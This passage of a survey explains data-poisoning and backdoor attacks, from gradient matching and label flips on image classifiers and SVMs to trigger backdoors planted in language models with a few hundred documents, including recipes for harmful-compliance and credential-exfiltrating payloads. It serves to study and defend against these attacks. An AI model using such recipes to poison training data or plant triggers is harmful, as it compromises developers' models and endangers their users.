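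If the attacker could add the otter photograph to the training data with the label "dog", ordinary training would teach the network the wrong answer. The gradient from that mislabelled photograph would push the parameters in the direction the attacker wants. Geiping and colleagues therefore alter the dog images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction:

1. Take a network that has already trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
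2. Compute the gradient of its loss on the otter photograph with the label "dog".
3. Compute the sum of the gradients on the altered dog images with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the alterations to reduce 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients, while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value.
5. Repeat for 250 steps, from eight random starting points, and keep the best result.

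This replaces the effect of an entire training run with the direction of a gradient at one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned while the victim trains, and the steps are small enough, the victim's training also reduces the attacker's loss. The attack enforces alignment only at those parameters, so it isn't guaranteed to last. In their measurements, though, the average alignment stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network, while it was consistently negative in a clean one.

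They estimated that MetaPoison, an earlier method that differentiates through a few training steps on many networks, would need over 500 days of GPU time to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. Gradient matching took less than four hours. At a poison rate of 0.05%, it succeeded 80% of the time against a newly trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network.

It also required less knowledge. The calculation uses only the altered images and a trained network, so the attacker does not need the rest of the victim's data. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the type of network but not its random starting parameters or the order in which it would receive the data.

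### Poison computed on a surrogate

An attacker who lacks the victim's data or model can compute poison on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. Demontis and colleagues analysed when this works. Suppose the attacker changes a poisoned point by a small distance ε in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about

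ε × ‖g‖ × cos φ,

where g is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the poisoned point and φ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the victim is and on how well the two gradients agree. A surrogate that points at right angles to the victim's gradient is useless, however well the attack works on the surrogate itself.

A third factor is how irregular the surrogate's loss is. A complex model's loss can have many local peaks that depend on its training data, and poison that reaches one of them may fail even against the same kind of model trained on different data. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so its peaks are more likely to correspond to weaknesses in other models. Demontis and colleagues support this account with experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Their attacker knows the features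 but not the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the victim.

Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) to compare attackers with different gaps in their knowledge. The name stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three describe what the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples (instances), and leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. Treating these dimensions separately is useful because not knowing the training data can affect an attack very differently from not knowing the algorithm. They also built StingRay, a targeted poisoning attack designed to get past existing defences, and found it practical on four classification tasks with three kinds of classifier.

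Jagielski and colleagues withheld only the training data from the attacker, who computed poison on a substitute dataset but still knew the features and the regression algorithm. The table gives the squared error this poison caused, divided by the error from poison computed on the victim's data. A value of 1 means lacking the victim's data made no difference.

| Dataset | LASSO | Ridge regression |
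|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Loan interest rates | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 |

In five of the six cases, the attacker with less knowledge did slightly or substantially better. Extra knowledge cannot make the best possible attack weaker, so either the full-knowledge attack missed better solutions or the difference is noise from averaging only five runs. Knowing the exact training data mattered little here, except for ridge regression on house prices, where the attack did half as much damage without it.

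In another experiment by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the attacker knew the exact training data but not the learning algorithm. Poison computed on one linear classifier did almost as much damage to the other. It did less damage to the ten-neuron network, but the effect was still noticeable. Poison computed on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. These results fit the explanation based on smooth surrogates, but a simple surrogate is not always enough. In a separate test, poison computed on logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network.

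### Changes in the training conditions

By 2020, researchers had published many poisoning attacks on neural networks with high success rates, but they had tested them under different conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared the attacks on common benchmarks and found that their success was highly sensitive to the test conditions and that they might not generalize to realistic settings.

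One of their benchmarks trains networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The attacker alters 1% of the training images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Geiping and colleagues reproduced the benchmark's results for four earlier attacks, two of which use triggers, and added their own. The attackers computed the poison on ResNet-18, except in the last row.

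| Attack | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier attacks | 0% | 1–4% | 1–3% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The earlier attacks failed even when the victim used the same type of network as the attacker, so an unfamiliar architecture was not the cause. At least one of them, Poison Frogs, depended on how the victim trained. It alters training images so that a network's internal features for them resemble its features for the target image. This can work if the victim fine-tunes a network whose features barely change, but a victim who trains from scratch learns new features, and the resemblance may disappear. When Geiping and colleagues tested this objective within their own framework, it succeeded 52.5% of the time on a six-layer network but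 only 1.25% on ResNet-18, although they allowed larger pixel changes on the six-layer network.

The success of gradient matching also depended on how the victim trained the model. It succeeded every time in a CIFAR-10 test when the victim used the images unchanged. When the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the images during training, a common practice called data augmentation, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91% when Geiping and colleagues applied similar random changes while computing the poison. The attacker needed to know only what kinds of changes to expect, not the exact changes the victim would make to each image.

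A similar remedy helped on VGG11, where computing the poison on a mixture of architectures raised success from 8% to 35% because the attacker no longer had to guess the right architecture. A commercial system with an unknown architecture was harder to attack. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing how. In all five runs, the attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions for the target image, but it came first in only one.

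### When full knowledge is not enough

Back-gradient optimization failed against a convolutional network even though the attacker had full knowledge. Muñoz-González and colleagues used it for indiscriminate poisoning of a network with more than 450,000 parameters, which learned to recognize the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added ten poisoned images to the 1,000 training images and optimized each of the ten twice. The error rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

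A lack of knowledge cannot explain this result. The approximate gradient may have been too inaccurate to find harmful points, or ten points may have been too few to do much damage to this network. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result makes the paper's broader conclusion, that a small fraction of poisoned data can significantly compromise neural networks, look too strong. The evidence for that conclusion comes from the ten-neuron network, at poison rates of up to 15%.

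Later research did not overturn the finding for indiscriminate attacks. Lu, Kamath and Yu's *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) again found limited damage. Their *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examined the limits of attacks that, like Mei and Zhu's, aim for particular model parameters.

Much of the difficulty probably comes from the goal of causing errors everywhere. In a linear classifier, every prediction depends on the same flat boundary, so one poisoned point that tilts the boundary can cause errors on many inputs. A large network can fit a few wrong examples while changing little elsewhere, and training on the clean examples, often 99% of the data, keeps correcting its other predictions. This flexibility makes widespread errors harder to cause but a single wrong answer easier. It may explain why gradient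 matching could change the prediction for a chosen image by poisoning 0.05% of the training data, even though the attacker did not know the victim's parameters.

The attacker's lack of knowledge better explains the failures on VGG11 and under data augmentation, since success rates recovered once the attacker prepared for several possibilities. Another reason gradient matching needs optimization is that the attacker cannot change labels. As Geiping and colleagues note, an attacker who could change them could simply insert the target image with the wrong label.

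## Attacks on linear classifiers that skip the bilevel problem

An attacker who controls labels can use simpler attacks than gradient matching, some of which predate the 2012 attack on SVMs. These attacks help show how much of the damage to older classifiers came from optimization and how much came from wrong labels alone.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter with emails that each contained a whole English dictionary. The filter trained on these emails as spam, so ordinary words began to count as signs of spam, and adding 101 such emails to 10,000 messages made the filter useless. The attacker needed to know only which language the victim's mail was in. Optimization would have added little, because SpamBayes scores each word separately. An extra word can only help the attack, so the best email for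 an attacker who knows nothing else contains every possible word. However, about 200 of these emails contained seven times as many tokens as the entire original training set.

### Random and chosen label flips

A label-flip attack changes the labels of some training examples but not the examples themselves. This is possible wherever users supply labels, as they do for shared spam filters. Random flips require no knowledge of the data or the model. Choosing the most harmful flips is a bilevel problem like the one in the 2012 attack, except that the attacker searches over sets of labels instead of pixel values.

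Biggio, Nelson and Laskov made a preliminary study of such attacks in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 label flips among 300 training examples by exhaustive search. They had over 7 × 10³⁰ combinations to check and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

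Their alternative, ALFA, replaces the bilevel problem with a single minimization. It looks for flipped labels that the original SVM fits badly but a retrained SVM would fit well. A retrained SVM that fits those labels will tend to do badly on correctly labelled data. The method works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the correct labels, and record the hinge loss of every example with its label kept and with its label flipped.
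2. Split each example's weight between its original and flipped versions, using any value between 0 and 1.
3. Train a new SVM on the weighted examples.
4. Keep that SVM fixed and shift weight towards the flipped labels that it fits much better than the original SVM did, without exceeding the attacker's budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result settles, then flip the labels with the highest weights.

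This usually took 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 examples. ALFA still needs the victim's training data, and it trains a new SVM in every round.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared it with random flips and with two rules that need only one trained SVM. Nearest-first flips the examples closest to the boundary, as a careless labeller might, and furthest-first flips those furthest from it. The table shows how many labels the attacker had to flip to raise the test error to 50%, which is no better than guessing on the balanced test sets. The figures are averages over ten real-world datasets, with 200 training examples each.

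| Strategy | Labels flipped, linear SVM | Labels flipped, RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest-first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Furthest-first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

For linear SVMs, the attacker's choice of which labels to flip mattered a great deal, but the simple furthest-first rule chose them about as well as ALFA. With an RBF kernel, ALFA needed about a third fewer flips than furthest-first. This is probably because an RBF boundary can bend around individual points, which makes the retrained boundary harder to predict from the original one. Furthest-first uses only the original boundary, while ALFA accounts for retraining.

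Reaching 50% error takes many flips, so these averages may understate the value of optimization to an attacker who can flip only a few labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that ALFA's advantage over furthest-first was greatest in that case. They also tested an SVM variant from the 2011 paper designed to tolerate label noise. It withstood random flips, but ALFA still badly degraded its performance.

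Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) compared more ways of choosing flips in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a paper from the mid-2010s. One treats the labels as continuous numbers and differentiates the KKT conditions, much as the 2012 attack does for pixels. On artificial data with a curved boundary, however, a greedy search that built up groups of flips did the most damage. By flipping 10% of the labels, it raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. The RBF kernel limits the influence of distant points, but this doesn't protect against label flips, because they leave the examples where they are.

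These experiments assume that the attacker knows the training data, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left attacks with limited knowledge to future work. An attacker who avoids the full bilevel problem may therefore still need almost as much information as in 2012.

### Placing poison where the data are densest

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà and colleagues removed the need for the victim's training data as well. The hammer in the title is bilevel optimization, and the nut is a linear classifier. Their attacker creates mislabelled points where the attacked class is densest. Against a classifier that separates 4s from 0s, for example, the attacker could create images that resemble many of the 4s and label them 0. A linear classifier has only one flat boundary, so it must either classify these images as 4s despite their labels or move the boundary and misclassify some genuine 4s.

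The attacker estimates the density from a surrogate dataset:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h),

where the xᵢ are the n surrogate examples of the attacked class and h is the average distance between pairs of them. Each surrogate example adds to the density in its neighbourhood, so p(x) is high where many examples lie close together.

The attacker draws a few surrogate images at random and builds the poisoned image as a weighted sum of them, instead of adjusting every pixel. Gradient ascent then adjusts the weights to increase the density p(x), keeping every pixel within its allowed range, until the density stops rising noticeably. About 15 images were enough for MNIST, which reduces the search from 784 variables to about 15. For CIFAR-10, 30 images worked best, which reduces it from 3,072 variables to 30.

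The density does not depend on the victim's model, so the attacker does not need to know the regularization constant or the decision boundary. The attacker still has to know the features, have examples from a similar source and control the labels.

Cinà and colleagues tested the density method on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using two pairs of classes each from MNIST (400 training images per pair) and CIFAR-10 (300 per pair). They compared it with the 2012 gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues on the SVMs, and with a similar bilevel attack by Demontis and colleagues on logistic regression. In both cases the density method did about as much damage as the bilevel attack, and sometimes more when the victim was weakly regularized (C = 100 instead of 1).

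It was also much faster because it never retrains the victim's model. The table shows the average time to create poison for 20% of the training set (100 images for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10), with C = 1.

| Victim | Classes | Bilevel attack | Density method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | MNIST, 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM | CIFAR-10, frog and ship | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
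| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10, frog and ship | 16,851 seconds | 9 seconds |

The bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours in the slowest of these cases, but only about two minutes against the SVMs, where few attackers would care about the time saved. Not needing the victim's training data is a bigger advantage, although the experiments tested this under favorable conditions. The surrogate images came from the same dataset as the victim's training images and outnumbered them, with 1,000 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

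A method that ignores the victim's model can match one that differentiates through its training, even though the two favour quite different places in a two-dimensional example from the paper. The bilevel objective is highest in a far corner, while the density is highest in the middle of the attacked class. The methods may perform similarly because pixel limits stop the bilevel attack from moving a point far enough to gain much, just as a limit on x removed all the benefit of optimization in the earlier least-squares example. Another possible reason is that at a poison rate of 20%, the number of mislabelled points may matter more than their exact positions.

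The bilevel attack must have stopped at a poor local maximum in the cases where the density method did more damage. A stronger search might make the bilevel attack more damaging again, but it would need even more computation.

The evidence is limited to linear models, and Cinà and colleagues leave nonlinear ones to future work. The CIFAR-10 images were larger than the MNIST ones, but the training set was smaller, with only 300 images, so the results don't support their claim that the attack works on large datasets. The experiments also provide little evidence about an attacker who can add only one point in a hundred or a thousand, when choosing its position well could matter more.

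### Planting a trigger in a simple classifier

Label flips and the density method have the same indiscriminate goal as the 2012 attack. The 250-document attack on language models differs from the 2012 attack in both goal and model, so comparing the two cannot show which difference made the later attack simple. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) changed the goal but kept the older models, planting backdoors in linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and RBF SVMs.

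Each classifier learned from 1,500 images to separate two classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In most experiments, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training data by adding a trigger to the images and labelling them as the other class. For MNIST, the trigger was a random 3 × 3 pixel patch in the lower right corner. They didn't calculate its pattern or position from the model. The trigger was a larger 8 × 8 pixel patch for CIFAR-10 and a faint pattern across the whole image for Imagenette. The CIFAR-10 and Imagenette classifiers worked on features from a pretrained neural network instead of raw pixels.

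A linear classifier can learn such a trigger in a simple way. The corner of an MNIST image is normally black, so adding a patch t changes the classifier's score from w·x + b to

w·x + b + w·t.

To learn the backdoor, the classifier needs weights that make w·t large enough to outweigh the rest of the image. It can do this mainly through the nine weights for the patch, which barely affect its predictions on clean digits. A poisoned SVM from the experiments has large weights in the lower right corner, which fits this account.

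The formula also shows that the patch shifts every image's score by the same amount, so a single patch can push images towards only one of the two classes. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues wanted images from each class to be misclassified as the other, so they had to give each class its own trigger.

Strong regularization should make any trigger harder to learn because it penalizes large weights, as measured by ‖w‖². To shift the score by Δ, the weights on the patch must contribute at least Δ²/‖t‖² to ‖w‖². Widening the patch from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels of similar brightness quadruples ‖t‖² and cuts this minimum to a quarter, so a larger trigger should be easier to learn.

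The experiments agree with both predictions. To measure how readily a model learns a backdoor, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues trained it to minimize

L(clean data) + β L(poisoned data) + λΩ(w),

where L is the loss, Ω(w) is the regularization penalty and λ sets its strength. (A large λ means strong regularization, the opposite of a large C.) They raised β from 0, where the model ignores the poison, to 1, where the poison counts in full, and tracked the loss on test images with the trigger. The starting slope of this curve comes from the same influence functions that Koh and Liang used, so a developer can compare many settings without retraining on the poison for each one.

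The loss fell faster with weaker regularization, more poison or a larger trigger. The researchers tried poison rates of 1%, 10% and 20% on these models, and report that a small share of poison suffices when the model is complex enough. Strongly regularized models generally learned the backdoor slowly, as did RBF SVMs with a small γ, which makes the boundary smoother.

At some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but mostly unaffected by the trigger. For RBF SVMs, the best balance came from a large λ and a small γ. One sentence in the paper places the settings with this balance at weak regularization for linear models, but this contradicts its other results and conclusion, so it is probably a mistake. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible, and strong regularization usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

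Changing the attack's goal clearly changed its effect on clean images, even though the models were similar. In the density experiments, adding mislabelled points to the training data of linear SVMs lowered their accuracy on clean images. In the trigger experiments, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant in models that were flexible enough, even at high poison rates. The two sets of experiments used training sets of different sizes, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The trigger experiments do show that the victim of simple trigger poisoning need not be a language model, or even a neural network.

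The kind of model still affects how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on all ten Imagenette classes, for 10 or 50 passes through the data. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

| Network | Passes | 5% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% |
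| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed between 95% and 99%. At a poison rate of 5%, the larger network and longer training both helped the attacker considerably, which fits the idea that a more complex model learns a trigger more easily. At 15%, the differences were much smaller because the attack already succeeded at least 88% of the time against every network.

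## How trigger poisoning of language models works and how little it needs

Trigger poisoning of language models grew out of earlier attacks on image classifiers. Fendley and colleagues trace the poisoning of deep neural networks to 2017, when Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in a training set so that the trained network would misclassify signs with stickers. Chen and colleagues published backdoor attacks on deep learning systems the same year. Tan, Huang and Li note in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) that tens of poisoned examples were often enough in these early attacks.

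The first trigger attacks on language models were much like earlier trigger attacks, but used text. The attacker inserted a rare string such as "cf" into some training sentences and gave those sentences the wrong class label. Later attacks targeted the text that a model generates, and within about two years they covered each of the main training stages.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned instruction tuning, the supervised stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their attack made the model express negative sentiment towards any word or phrase the attacker chose. According to Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough for T5, an early model that turns one text into another. Also in 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. Their trigger made the language model comply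 with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to pretraining, with an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. They tried several payloads, including producing gibberish, complying with harmful requests, stating false beliefs and disclosing private text from the prompt. The gibberish backdoor survived later fine-tuning, but the harmful-compliance backdoor mostly did not.

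For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a poisoning budget of 0.1% comes to 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their results do not show whether a larger corpus needs more poison. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to test this.

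### What a poisoned document contains

A poisoned document has some ordinary text, the trigger and the payload, in that order. Souly and colleagues made theirs as follows:

1. Copy up to the first 1,000 characters of a public-domain document from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Add the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets.
3. Add 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary.

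The developer trains the model on this document as on any other. The model cannot predict the random tokens after the trigger, but it can lower its loss on them by spreading its probability over the whole vocabulary instead of concentrating it on ordinary text. When a later prompt contains the trigger, the model samples from that flat distribution and outputs gibberish. If the payload is meaningful text, such as a German translation, the model can learn to predict the actual words.

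The attacker does not need to compute a gradient, because they can write the desired behaviour directly into the training data. Attackers in the 2012 SVM attack and in gradient matching could not do this, so they had to calculate their poison. During training, the victim's optimizer computes the gradient of the loss on the text after the trigger and moves the parameters towards producing the payload.

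The attacker does not need to query the model either, and none of the three steps depends on its architecture, its parameters or the rest of its training corpus. The attacker must still choose a trigger that rarely occurs elsewhere, get the documents into the corpus and guess how many are enough.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of data. They poisoned each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 documents in separate runs, scattering the documents at random through the training data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

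The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. That average is higher than the recipe seems to allow, probably because the models' own tokenizer splits the gibberish into smaller pieces.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
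| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They measured the attack by perplexity, which describes how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely options. Each model continued 300 passages that it had not trained on, with and without the trigger at the end. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded at that point. The measure is an average, so unlike an attack success rate it does not give the share of prompts on which the payload appeared.

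The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The largest model learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents as the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The experiments used only three document counts, so the final results only roughly establish that the requirement is constant. They would look the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest needed 240. The timing of the backdoor during training gives finer evidence. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, models of different sizes had seen the same number of them halfway through training, but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor still appeared at a similar stage across model sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 documents. If the poison rate had decided the outcome,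 the larger models should have acquired the backdoor later.

Model size and the amount of data grew together in the main runs. A larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide some of the effect of diluting the poison with clean text. Training the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the data separates the two factors, but only over a fourfold range of data.

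Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because an attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents in a larger corpus. This extrapolation is reasonable, but they trained no model above 13 billion parameters from scratch. Gibberish is also a very simple payload, which they chose partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor in these 72 models would survive post-training.

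### Switching to German on Pythia

A second set of pretraining experiments used a less crude payload. The trigger was three Latin-sounding words, meant to make the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues would have preferred a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, but a model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text even without a trigger, so they could not have measured that backdoor until after safety training.

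To save computation, the researchers resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from its halfway point. In each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random position in a passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation. They trained for 300 steps at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had seen much more clean text.

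When Souly and colleagues raised the poisoned share of a batch (the group of examples used for one parameter update) from 10% to 25% or 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same attack success rate. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so extra examples within one update are partly wasted. This should matter little for a realistic attack on pretraining, because 250 documents scattered over 260 billion tokens would rarely fall into the same batch at Pythia's batch size of 1,024 passages.

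In another test, the researchers trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches made up entirely of poison. The checkpoints came from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, the middle, and very near the end. All three switched language reliably after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 passages. The number of poisoned passages needed was again constant across different amounts of clean data, but it was far higher than 250 and depended on how the poison reached the model.

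The backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. When the poison came in five batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, but Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes the backdoor last longest.

They also simulated safety training by treating German answers as the bad behaviour and fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English. Training on 2,000 examples, none with the trigger, brought the attack success rate close to zero. In a GPT-3.5-turbo model they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%. However, this training targeted the payload itself, and a developer who did not expect a switch to German would have no reason to include those examples.

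### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning allowed Souly and colleagues to test a harmful payload. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, on a mixture of three kinds of data:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers
- harmful questions with refusals
- harmful questions followed by the trigger, with harmful answers

The dataset always contained as many refusals as poisoned examples. Its total size ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so the dilution of the poison varied much more than in the pretraining runs. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack success rate.

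The backdoor was also fairly precise. A model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, refused all of those without it and refused 93% of those with a similar phrase. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples lowered the score to 50%, so the poison was not the cause.

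The position of the poisoned examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. Mixing them randomly with the clean examples worked best. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. When they came last, 100 worked well but 20 did not, although 20 were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the model to a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

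They repeated the harmful-compliance and German experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which gave them no access to the model's parameters. For the German payload, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They fitted the following formula to the results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

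where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in the dataset, from 1,000 to 100,000, adds only about five poisoned examples to the number needed for any given success rate. The formula should not be read too literally. It predicts a success rate of 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the runs needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data.

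The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, had a much larger effect. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who knows that clean data hardly matters may still misjudge the number needed by a factor of four or more, because the developer chooses the learning rate.

### Poisoned examples that only answer "Sure"

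Tan, Huang and Li left out the payload that the attacker wrote into the data in the experiments so far. They added a single trigger word to harmful questions and paired each question with the one-word answer "Sure", so a filter that looked for harmful answers in the training set would find none. As in the Llama experiments above, they added an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each with a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. The attacker could be a contractor who supplies data and has no access to the model's parameters or gradients.

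Researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, both models began almost every answer to a triggered question with "Sure", and in 60–80% of cases they continued with harmful content. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold stayed near 50 across model and dataset sizes. The choice of trigger made little difference to the success rate, whether it was a common word ("make"), a rare one ("xylophone") or an unusual Chinese character.

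GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" after about 50 examples, but its answers ended there, so its rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which seems plausible, although they could not inspect that training. Comparisons of poison counts therefore depend on how success is defined, since the same 50 examples taught all three models to answer "Sure" but led only two to give harmful answers.

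Tan and colleagues also removed every harmful question from the fine-tuning data and attached the trigger to harmless questions instead, so the poisoned questions were unlike the ones the attacker cared about. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples, three times as many as before, to reliably answer "Sure". The attack was also much less effective, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model giving harmful answers to about 20% of triggered questions, compared with 5% without the trigger.

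The trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples with such a trigger gave an average success rate of 91%. Models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters learned triggers of this kind.

### Later tests of the constant count

Some researchers have since varied the payload and the clean data more widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to work as a software agent. The trigger was a system date in 2026. The payload was an extra command, issued alongside the one the user had asked for, that uploads the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones.

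No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when poison made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. The proportion of poisoned data did not predict success, which agrees with Souly and colleagues, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was at least ten times higher than for the "Sure" backdoor. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

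Clean examples also helped keep the backdoor hidden in these runs, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection needs the victim's clean data. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones issued the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the backdoor formed only when clean data was added. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of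 the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

This payload is unusual because no German appears in the training data, but Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. On other digits, the patch produced a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

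These results suggest that clean data can make a difference. The attack in the German experiment still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number was not always enough. Clean examples helped the attack most when they differed from the poisoned ones only in the trigger and the payload. Souly et al. and Tan et al. both paired each poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful question, so their fine-tuning data always contained this contrast. An attacker might need more poisoned examples than they did if the victim's data has no such refusals.

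A harder payload, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script, also failed with 250 poisoned documents, the number that had worked for gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands. In all five runs with 250 documents, across the three sizes, the agents never issued the attacker's command, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

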